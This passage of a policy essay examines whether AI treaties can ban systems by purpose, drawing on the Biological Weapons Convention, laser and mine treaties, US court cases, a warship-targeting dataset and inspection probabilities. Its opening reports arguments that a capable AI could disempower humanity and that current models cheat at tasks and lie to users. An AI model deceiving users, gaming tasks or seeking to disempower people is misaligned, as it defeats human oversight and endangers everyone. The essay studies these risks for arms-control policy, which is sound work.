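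Scher and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable AI system might disempower humanity, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of doing something else. They note that training sets a model's parameters, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Current models sometimes cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. As models become better at long tasks, they also become better at pursuing whatever goals they have.

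People disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These are opinions about something that has never happened, but Amodei's example shows that a developer can take the danger seriously and still keep building AI.

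If the argument is right, a purpose test fails even when everyone tells the truth. The worry under the BWC is that a laboratory will lie about its vaccine research, but an AI company could honestly say that it wants to cure diseases, show an inspector every document it has, and still build the system that Scher and colleagues fear.

The BWC has the same gap. It does not cover the accidental escape of a virus from a vaccine laboratory, a risk that governments leave to safety rules. An AI treaty could also leave accidents to safety rules if they were small enough to learn from. Scher and colleagues think humanity could not recover from the accident they fear, so they want governments to act before anyone builds the system.

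Lewis, by contrast, wants to stop people who intend harm, so a purpose test suits his view quite well. He argues that AI can improve weapons but is not itself a weapon, and that governments should therefore amend existing treaties. He thinks they may never need one specifically for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that governments would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit. He is discussing when to relax an agreement, but the point applies equally to what the agreement bans.

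### Banning a kind of system, whatever the motive

Drafters can answer the objection by separating a developer's motive from what the developer is trying to build. A company might plan to cure cancer by building a machine more intelligent than any scientist. A treaty could ban work on that machine whatever the motive, just as the nuclear test ban prohibits nuclear explosions whatever the reason for them.

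Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed this kind of rule, under which states would prohibit developing or using artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes". He defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. Scher and colleagues similarly propose forbidding states to develop superintelligence, or seek to develop it, "by any means".

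They also want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) by accident. They contrast this with the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but does not stop anyone from making such a laser unintentionally. Their draft therefore forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how close to ASI is too close.

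A rule like this is object-based once the system exists, because nobody has to ask why its owner built it. Before that, somebody has to decide whether a project is an attempt to build one. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) asked how to define AGI or "trying to write an AGI". Such attempts are sometimes easy to identify now, because several companies say openly that they want to surpass human abilities. A ban would probably end such statements within days, and the same work would continue under another description, such as making a better office assistant.

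*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises proposals that define the banned technology as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A rule defined by that outcome would apply only after extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. A similar criticism applies to the institute's draft, whose definition of superintelligence covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability.

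Her objection goes too far when applied to a ban on attempts, since courts can punish attempted murder while the victim is still alive. It is stronger where nobody knows which steps lead to the result. She adds that courts can tolerate vague definitions of ordinary crimes because society survives the courts' mistakes. She also expects an AGI ban to copy the EU's AI Act, with fines that companies would treat as a cost of doing business.

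Her remedy is strict liability, which holds someone responsible without proof of intent or fault. It would apply to abilities that serve as warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She offers these as examples, not a complete list. Her nuclear examples support her less well than she suggests. The 8 kilograms of plutonium she cites is a benchmark for inspectors, and no treaty forbids Japan from owning thousands of times as much. But her main point holds, because a rule about abilities can apply before a disaster and doesn't require proof of a developer's intent.

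### Presuming the aim

Scher and colleagues avoid having to prove an aim by presuming it. Under Article II of their draft, AI development "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training, which are mainly limits on compute, and the coalition's technical body has not authorised it.

Suppose a weather agency trains an enormous forecasting model without asking anyone. Under the draft, the agency would be presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence, even if all its internal emails showed that it only wanted to forecast the weather. The institute's clause does not mention a right to rebut this presumption, although the EU's AI Act gives companies a right of rebuttal.

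That is harsh on the agency, but it could have avoided the result by applying for an exception first. The technical body may make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even for training above the strictest limit. The United States and China, the first members of the draft's Executive Council, could each veto an exception. A permitted purpose can therefore be grounds for a licence, but the developer has to explain that purpose before it starts, and without an explanation the work remains banned.

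The presumption also makes it easier for states to enforce the agreement against each other. A government that found a secret data centre would only have to show the size of the training run and the lack of permission, not what the other side was trying to build there. The presumption would not help against a project that stayed under the limits by using a better method.

### Restricting research by its effect

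The draft covers better methods in Article VIII, which restricts research according to its likely effect. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. Four kinds of work fall under the restriction:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the compute it needs
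- methods of training across many scattered computers, outside monitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Article permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". A special division would sort the restricted work into research that states must monitor and research that they must prohibit.

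An effect test covers work by a sincere scientist that a purpose test would allow, but it requires somebody to predict the effect, which can be difficult. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate languages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator in 2017 might well have approved the work, since translation looks like a specific application. For surprises of this kind, the draft would have each country set up a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

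One of the drafters has publicly acknowledged that the team does not yet have good answers on the details of Article VIII. People discussing the draft have suggested clearer rules. One would require developers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and not one as broad as predicting text. Another would make a method illegal if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. The second rule would eventually have covered the transformer, but only after its publication.

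Until someone settles the details, much depends on the officials who would interpret the Article. If delay posed a security risk, they could move the boundary immediately for thirty days, but keeping the change would require the agreement of both the US and Chinese governments. Those two countries have the largest AI industries, so their governments have the strongest reasons to keep the boundary loose.

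### Intent or capability

Gupta and Reddie define weaponisation in a way that does not require proof of intent. AI is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make such effects materially easier. It is also weaponised if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things. They include capability because intent is "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention". A system that can design new pathogens therefore counts as weaponised, whatever its developer says about it.

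The word "immediate" limits the definition to capabilities that already exist or need only cheap modifications. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets falls outside it, which sensibly protects ordinary farming software. But the definition will cover more such models as retraining gets easier.

In other ways, the definition is very broad. It counts a general-purpose model as weaponised if the model can write working attacks on unknown software flaws, even if a hospital uses it only to repair its own network. "Asymmetric advantage" can also cover systems that optimise logistics. Gupta and Reddie would exempt a large model in benign use if there is no credible way to misuse it, but the most capable models will rarely meet that condition. A treaty ban based on this definition would be like the Chemical Weapons Convention banning toxic chemicals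 with no exemption for permitted purposes. The definition makes more sense as a trigger for testing and export licences, which is how they propose to use it.

The table applies the three approaches to the four systems.

| System | Specimen clause | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Definition by Gupta and Reddie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting model | Covered, unless "peaceful" includes defence | Not covered if the training is small | Weaponised |
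| Protein-design model | Covered if its task does not justify its abilities | Permitted as a specific application, within the training limits | Weaponised if it can design new pathogens |
| Frontier general-purpose model | Mostly not covered | New training above the limit is illegal without an exception | Weaponised if it can, for example, attack unknown software flaws |
| System that automates AI research | Not covered | Covered where it improves general training methods | Mostly not covered |

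Only the institute's draft does much about loss of control, and it does least about the targeting model, which has the most obviously hostile purpose of the four. Gupta and Reddie would call that a mistake. They report that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips.

### What governments are discussing

Talks between governments are still far from any of these texts. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side also wanted to share good practice in testing advanced models.

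Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

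The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what these would cover or when negotiators would write them. At a summit in Shenzhen the same week, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The understanding on military decisions is much weaker than the specimen clause, because it would govern how an army uses a targeting model but let the army keep the model. Lewis considered a promise closer to the clause, in which national leaders would commit not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. He thought it unlikely for now, since China and Russia were preoccupied and the Trump administration preferred to talk about trade. The promise would add little to their formal obligations, because all three countries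 have already promised in the BWC not to develop biological weapons.

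## Can an AI model's design show what it is for?

An AI model's design is good evidence of its purpose when the model does one thing and that thing has few lawful uses. A model that finds radar panels on warships nearly fits this description, while a general-purpose chatbot is at the other extreme. Treaty drafters and courts have faced the same difficulty in judging purpose from design with shells, lasers, pipes and video recorders, and their distinctions apply fairly well to AI.

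### "Specifically designed" and "designed to"

The CWC's test for munitions, "specifically designed", is easy to apply to a gas shell. The same words were harder to apply in 1995, when states negotiated the protocol on blinding lasers, because armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and those lasers could also injure eyes.

The delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that the Americans thought the word covered lasers that had blinding as only one of their functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The International Committee of the Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word. The final *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore covers lasers "specifically designed,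 as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" to blind people permanently.

An AI agreement would need the same clarification. Suppose a navy buys software from a company that plots routes, monitors engines and chooses targets, and a treaty bans AI "specifically designed" to choose targets. On the French reading, the engine monitoring alone would make the software lawful. On the British reading, somebody would have to decide which function was the main one. The protocol's final wording would cover the software because one banned function is enough.

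Two portable lasers were close to going on sale while states prepared for the negotiations. The Chinese company Norinco made the first, and its sales leaflet said one of its major applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The second, an American device that fitted on a rifle, could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, but its developers described it as a way to detect and jam optical equipment. Doswald-Beck points out that this purpose made no sense for targets such as ordinary binoculars, because a laser doesn't affect the binoculars but blinds the person looking through them. The US Defense Department ordered the army to stop the programme on 5 October 1995, the day of the last negotiating session, so the protocol's members never had to judge it.

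The protocol bans using and transferring these weapons but not producing them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. An AI agreement that bans development would need the same kind of inspection, because nobody can judge a design without seeing it.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A 1996 protocol had used the phrase "primarily designed", and critics feared that a state could give a mine a second function and then claim the protocol did not cover it. The drafters of the 1997 treaty left out "primarily".

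A mine's trigger is usually good evidence of its purpose. A mine that explodes under ten kilograms is meant for people, while one that needs 150 kilograms is meant for vehicles. The treaty lets a soldier fire the American Claymore mine by remote control but not connect it to a tripwire, so whether its use is lawful depends on how the soldier sets it up. Members still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person could set them off. Even so, an engineer can settle most cases by testing the mine, without asking what the manufacturer intended.

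### Pipes, video recorders and file sharing

American courts have often had to decide what ordinary goods are for. In 1990 police in Iowa searched a shop and seized pipes, scales, powders for diluting cocaine and advertisements for "Coke Kits". A federal law had banned the sale of drug paraphernalia, defined as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the owner's conviction in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994).

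The Supreme Court held that a bong, a water pipe for smoking cannabis, is "designed for use" with drugs whatever its seller knows or intends, because of its "objective features", meaning those its manufacturer gave it. The justices dismissed other uses, such as keeping flowers in it, as contrived. Scales, razor blades and mirrors have many lawful uses, so for these the court also considered the instructions that came with them, how the shop displayed them and how customers in general were likely to use them. A box of paper clips would not become drug paraphernalia just because one customer mentioned a plan to hold cannabis cigarettes with them.

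The court also did not require proof that the seller wanted customers to take drugs. A shopkeeper's purpose is to sell things, and many do not care how customers use them, so it was enough that the owner knew her customers would probably use the goods with drugs. Many AI developers would be in a similar position. If a treaty required proof of a hostile purpose, a company that sold hacking tools to anyone who paid could truthfully say it only wanted the money.

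Copyright judges have been more lenient towards sellers. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, whose customers used its video recorders to copy television programmes. Most people recorded a programme to watch it later, which the court considered lawful. It held that selling a machine with substantial lawful uses was not enough to show that Sony intended to break the law. Intent could be inferred from the sale alone only if the product was "good for nothing else".

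The makers of two file-sharing programs, Grokster and Morpheus, relied on this rule when film and music companies sued them. The programs had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's works, but a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because of what the companies had said and done, without deciding whether the lawful uses were substantial enough. Both companies had pursued former users of Napster, which had also been sued over copyright. The technology chief at StreamCast, which made Morpheus, had said the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, which the court thought strengthened the other evidence.

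In March 2026 the court narrowed the rule in a case against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider now has the necessary intent only if it encouraged illegal copying or tailored its service to such copying. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that a service is "tailored" in this sense if it has no substantial lawful uses. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users copy. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability unnecessarily.

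Treaty drafters need not be as lenient as the courts, because the courts were partly protecting new technology from lawsuits, and an illegal copy of a song does far less harm than a nerve agent. But the courts' method is useful. If a product has only one realistic use, its design is enough evidence of purpose. If it has several, a court has to look at how the maker promoted it, what they wrote and which precautions they took.

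### Training data

The data a developer collects for a narrow model can be very specific evidence of what the model is for, because someone had to choose and label them. In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found Zhousidun, the Chinese dataset of American and allied warships, on a public website for sharing image collections. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) count 608 photographs and satellite images in the dataset, with boxes drawn around the ships' radar panels and missile launchers.

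Gupta and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on ship detection and similar work and concluded that almost all modern methods draw one box around the whole ship. People who want to catch illegal fishing boats or ships that evade sanctions don't need separate boxes around a ship's parts, but an attacker who wants to disable a destroyer has an obvious reason to know where its radar is.

The boxes still do not show who wanted the information. The uploader's username points to ShanghaiTech University, and the researchers suspect the publication was an accident. They could not tell whether the dataset came from an academic testing new tools, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. In 2026, two of them, Gupta and Reddie, less cautiously described the dataset as made for targeting.

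The Berkeley team then trained such a model and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it found the right components without false alarms. It scored 0.93 on the dataset's own test images but only 0.45 on computer-generated pictures of a destroyer at sea. In those pictures it found about a quarter of the components, although 87 per cent of its detections were correct. The researchers doubted that any military would use a model this weak, but thought that a small number of real images could make it powerful.

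They also published their code and the trained model. Anyone who found those files on a computer could tell that the model looks for radar panels, but not whether the computer belonged to a weapons developer or to a researcher assessing the threat. A navy might train the same model to learn how easily drones could find the radar on its own ships.

Training data are much weaker evidence of a language model's purpose. The text developers collect for these models usually includes chemistry textbooks, military history and discussions of software flaws. A developer planning a weapon and one planning a homework assistant could start with the same collection. Inspectors may also have only the finished model, and they cannot recover a list of its training documents from the weights. They would then have to test the model's abilities and guess what data produced them.

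### Training objective and fine-tuning

The training objective is the score that training is designed to improve. Most language models start with the same objective, text prediction, whatever the developer plans to use them for. In specialised systems the score can be more informative about purpose, but it is also easy to change.

In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with the software they used to look for new medicines. The software proposes molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be poisonous. The scientists reversed the scoring to favor poisonous molecules. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that the system suggested 40,000 possible weapons in six hours. These were only predictions, and the scientists did not make the molecules. Making a poison and delivering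 it to victims are separate and difficult steps.

The same design served both purposes, so only the reversed score distinguished them. An inspector who found that score would have had strong evidence of a harmful purpose, since hardly anyone developing medicines wants molecules that are as poisonous as possible. A pesticide company also rewards toxicity, but its score should favour compounds that kill insects and spare people. However, a developer could hide this evidence by restoring the normal setting before an inspector arrived.

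Fine-tuning is better evidence of a model's purpose than the initial training of a general-purpose model, because developers usually choose the extra data for a particular task. An image model fine-tuned on thousands of drone photographs of one army's vehicles has a fairly clear function. But the same task can serve different ends. The Ploughshares Monitor notes that computer vision in Ukraine has helped track Russian troop movements and identify suspected war criminals. A prosecutor's office and an artillery unit might fine-tune a model on many of the same pictures.

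If inspectors have both an original model and an altered copy, they can see that the weights differ, but they have to test both to learn what the change did. If the altered copy no longer refuses dangerous requests, a criminal or a safety tester may have made the change.

### Missing data and refusals

Some developers of biological models have deliberately left dangerous viruses out of their training data. The Arc Institute in California and its partners trained Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, on the genomes of a vast range of living things but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, removed data on viruses and some toxins from the training data for the open version of its ESM3 model.

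Leaving data on animal viruses out of a model's training is fairly good evidence that the model is not for making germ weapons, because the developer also gave up abilities that would help people design vaccines. Testers can check the developer's claim by measuring whether the model does badly on the excluded viruses. But this evidence covers only one copy of the model at one time. Someone with the virus data could fine-tune a downloaded copy to restore some of the missing ability, and a government could publish a filtered model while keeping an unfiltered one for itself.

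Including virus data is much weaker evidence of a harmful purpose than excluding it is of a peaceful one. The developer may be working on vaccines or may never have considered leaving the data out. If most developers started to exclude virus data, including it would become more suspicious, much as a drug company would now have to explain why it wanted a stock of sarin.

Similarly, a developer who trained a model to refuse requests for help with poisons has made an effort to prevent that use, and testers can check how reliably the model refuses. If a model never refuses anything, that proves little about its purpose, because models do not refuse until a developer trains them to, and many researchers prefer models that don't refuse.

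A model's selective refusals would be stronger evidence of its purpose. Some ransomware, which is software that locks people's files until they pay, checks a computer's language settings and stops if they are Russian, evidently to avoid trouble with the Russian police. If a hacking model worked against hospitals everywhere except in the country that built it, its developer would struggle to pass it off as a tool for testing security. But a developer who saw an inspection coming could remove the restriction.

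### Evaluations, connections and hardware

A developer's tests show which abilities the developer cared about, but weapons makers and safety testers often care about the same ones. The Berkeley researchers tested their radar-finding model on a simulated destroyer in moderate seas, with views from the height of a small drone. From the description alone, this looks more like preparation for an attack than anything in the original dataset does. Gupta and Reddie also want public testers to measure how well AI systems recognise targets when sensors fail or an enemy jams them, which an arms manufacturer would want to know too.

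A developer's reaction to test results is better evidence of a model's purpose than the tests themselves. A company that learns its chatbot can help a poisoner might add safeguards and test again, while a weapons programme would keep the ability and try to improve it. To tell them apart, inspectors would need a series of dated test results and the version of the model used for each.

The equipment a model is connected to can be the most specific evidence of its purpose. If software passes a model's output directly to a drone's bomb release, the model's purpose is clear, even though a farmer's drone might use a very similar model to find weeds and open a spray nozzle. However, developers often connect a model to weapons only near the end of a project, and they can disconnect it quickly.

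For a general-purpose model, the evidence of purpose is mostly in the parts that people add to it. A defence ministry could connect an ordinary chatbot to live drone images and give it standing instructions to choose targets. The instructions would clearly state its purpose, but they might be a page of text that someone could delete in a second.

The choice of hardware is less informative. Gupta and colleagues used an older type of image model because newer ones, although more accurate, are harder to run on small drones. A developer who makes the same choice probably wants the model to work on a small device without an internet connection, but that device could be a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, or a warehouse robot. Ukraine's military runs its small models on modest chips, Nvidia's Jetson Orins, according to Gupta and Reddie, but robot makers buy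 them too. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they could not learn from the count what a model is for.

### Which models carry their purpose in their design

A model's design usually shows its function, but the function indicates a purpose only if it has few uses. The purpose of some narrow models is therefore almost as open to dispute as that of a chatbot.

| Model | What its design shows | What it leaves open |
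|---|---|---|
| Finds radar panels and launchers on warships | It locates parts that an attacker would aim at | Whether its owner plans to attack ships, protect them or study the threat |
| Finds flaws in software | It can find ways into a computer | Whether its owner repairs the flaws or exploits them |
| Predicts which molecules are poisonous | It can tell poisons from safer compounds | Whether its owner avoids the poisons or looks for them |
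| Answers questions on any subject | It has wide abilities | Nearly every question about its purpose |

Of the four models, the radar-finding model is most like a bong, because its owner can offer only a few innocent explanations and inspectors can check them. A navy that says it uses the model to protect its own ships should have pictures of them, reports on how hard they are to detect and perhaps some changes to their paint or equipment. If the model recognises only another country's destroyers, that explanation fails.

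A model that finds software flaws is as narrow as the radar-finding model, but it has substantial lawful uses, as Sony's video recorder did. A treaty ban on models "specifically designed to find software flaws" would be clear and enforceable, but it would also prohibit much of the work that keeps hospitals and banks safe.

The phrase "specifically designed" hardly makes sense for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot predict every ability it will have and does not design each one the way an engineer designs a pressure plate. A ban based on specific design would not cover such a model, however dangerous it was. Adapted versions are the exception, because the data, instructions and connections added to them may show a purpose that the original model does not.

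### Written records

A developer's documents can show a product's purpose when its design cannot. The file-sharing companies' software could be used lawfully, but StreamCast's internal messages showed that its motives were not innocent. The EU's AI Act goes further and makes the provider's own documents the main test of intended purpose.

Records differ a great deal in their value as evidence. StreamCast's managers did not expect film companies to read their internal messages, so the messages were believable. The film companies got them because American courts can order parties to a lawsuit to hand over documents. Treaty inspectors seldom have such powers, and a government can classify its weapons plans. Documents written for outsiders are weaker evidence, as the American rifle laser shows. Norinco's leaflet was unusually frank, but Norinco wrote it before any treaty banned the product.

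False documents are also easy to produce. A weapons laboratory could write a convincing proposal for research on tomato diseases in an afternoon. Collecting thousands of pictures of sick tomato plants and training a model to recognise them would take far longer, and the model would be useless for finding warships. For a narrow model, design is therefore harder to fake than paperwork, and inspectors should give it more weight when the two conflict.

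With a general-purpose model, the laboratory would not need to fake the design. It could write the tomato proposal and run the same chatbot as everyone else, which really would answer questions about tomatoes. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on records, including logs of what people had asked the model to do. Logs are harder to invent than a proposal because they have to match the computer's running time and the users' other work. But a laboratory can delete them, and a government may refuse to show them because they contain secrets unrelated to weapons.

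## Why is a purpose-based ban weak when intent cannot be observed?

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC, joined it, and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history while a member. It hid most of the work in civilian institutes whose germs and equipment also had peaceful uses. Other governments learned how big the programme was only when insiders left the country and described it. Foreign experts then visited the institutes but still could not prove what the work had been for.

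### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme began before the BWC. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates its first generation from about 1928, when the army started turning natural germs such as anthrax and plague into weapons. A second generation began around 1972, the year the BWC opened for signature, and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. One branch, code-named Ferment, worked on weapons against people, and another, Ekology, worked on weapons against animals and plants.

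Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, which presented itself as a pharmaceutical organisation. Estimates of total staff run to tens of thousands. The secret breach lasted more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

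The cover was convincing because the Soviet Union did need vaccines, antibiotics and pesticides, and a fermenter that grows one bacterium can usually grow another.

The first strong hint came from an accident in the spring of 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found credible because livestock do catch anthrax. In the 1990s researchers showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

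In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 the two governments sent experts to visit four Biopreparat sites. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who defected in 1992, had helped prepare the sites for the visits.

The visitors saw large fermenters, high-security laboratories and chambers for testing airborne germs. Their hosts said the work was for vaccines and protection. A test chamber can show whether a vaccine protects animals that inhale a germ or how well a weapon would infect them, so the visitors could learn little about the purpose of the work from the equipment. The most revealing evidence may have come from a laboratory worker at an institute in Siberia, who told a British inspector that the staff were working with smallpox. Only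 two laboratories in the world, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to hold the virus. The institute's managers denied the worker's account.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the BWC, and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military sites. They made several visits but could not agree on terms for visiting military sites, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s.

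Zilinskas writes that outsiders still cannot enter Russia's military biological institutes, and that high officials have claimed since Vladimir Putin's election that the Soviet programme was strictly defensive. The programme's documents remain classified. Most of what historians know comes from former Biopreparat staff, and even its managers were not cleared to know about decisions made at the highest level. Their accounts are therefore much better evidence of what the programme did than of why Soviet leaders wanted it.

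### Attempts to add inspections

In 1991 the BWC's members set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to look for verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The measures had to show whether a state's biological agents failed the "no justification" test. This was hard because a justification depends partly on plans and needs that instruments cannot detect.

The group assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to on-site sampling. In 1993 it concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence in compliance. The members then negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

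In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Governments knew that Washington disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the negotiating format as well (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, 2002). American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence and trade secrets. Critics suspected that the government also wanted to protect its secret biodefence work, some of which the *New York Times* revealed that September.

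The objection about cheats had some force, given what visitors to Biopreparat had failed to establish. But the American alternative was even weaker. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes the American proposal for international investigations of suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, in which the investigated state would have kept control of the area. Unlike a European proposal, it did not cover suspicious laboratories.

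The review conference collapsed that December. Less than two hours before it was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. The chairman, who called the final declaration "95 percent ready", adjourned the meeting for a year.

Discussions then remained largely stagnant, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which compares the BWC to "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In 2022 the members created a working group to develop ways of strengthening the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). In September 2025 President Trump proposed a verification system that would use AI. The Trench's piece on the offer has a sceptical title, *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

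Members of the BWC Working Group had agreed on about half of their draft report by December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), and on 93.5 per cent by the end of August 2026, though some of that agreement was only informal. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador's warning that the process "risks imploding" if the members fail to finish. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Every member has to consent to the report, and no state is bound by any paragraph it has accepted unless the members adopt the whole document. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. The United States has queried the words "legally-binding".

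Even if the talks succeed, inspections would not come soon, because the draft report would have the 2027 review conference create another group to discuss verification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members already disagree about the new group's scope. The United States wanted it to consider only Articles I and II, while others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including the article on peaceful cooperation. A compromise in August drew on the wording of Article I. CBW Events also notes that diplomats rarely mention the general purpose criterion directly, although analysts regard it as the key to verifying compliance.

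### What an inspection can prove

Probability theory shows why the Biopreparat visits proved so little. Suppose a government believes that 5 per cent of foreign laboratories of a certain kind do prohibited work. Its inspectors look for a sign, such as a chamber for testing airborne germs, that is found in 80 per cent of the laboratories doing prohibited work and 20 per cent of the others. The table shows what they would find in 1,000 such laboratories.

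| Result of the inspection | Prohibited programmes | Permitted programmes | Chance that a programme with this result is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Sign absent | 10 | 760 | 1% |

The sign is four times as common in prohibited programmes, yet most programmes that have it are innocent because innocent programmes are so much more numerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

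odds after the inspection = odds before × (chance of the sign if prohibited ÷ chance of the sign if permitted)

The odds before the inspection are 1 to 19. The division gives 4, so the odds afterwards are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent.

If prohibited and permitted work look exactly alike, any sign inspectors find is equally common in both. Dividing its frequency in prohibited work by its frequency in permitted work gives 1, so even a long inspection doesn't change the odds that the work is prohibited.

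The outcome now depends on the burden of proof. If the accuser must show that prohibited work is more likely than not, a 17 per cent probability is far too low, and the state is cleared. The same rule clears all 50 prohibited programmes in the table. If the state must instead show with 95 per cent certainty that its purpose is peaceful, it fails, because the probability after the inspection is only 83 per cent. That rule condemns all 230 programmes with the sign, 190 of them innocent, and still misses the 10 prohibited programmes that lack the sign.

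Changing the burden only changes who suffers from the mistakes, and reducing their number takes better evidence. Five signs as strong as this one would raise the probability of prohibited work from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent if they were independent, but signs of a secret programme seldom are. A government that builds a false vaccine institute will also give it vaccine scientists, purchase orders and published papers, so an inspector who checks all of these may be checking the same lie several times. A government that learns which signs inspectors look for can also remove them, as Biopreparat's managers tried to do.

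Governments also differ in how likely they think cheating is before they see any evidence. A government that gave an ally a 1 per cent chance of cheating would raise its estimate to 4 per cent on seeing the sign, while one that gave a rival a 50 per cent chance would raise it to 80 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. If prohibited and permitted work looked alike, no inspection could raise a government's estimate from 10 per cent to the 95 per cent standard.

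These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because so few secret programmes have come to light that there is little to count.

### Is the purpose of AI work harder to see?

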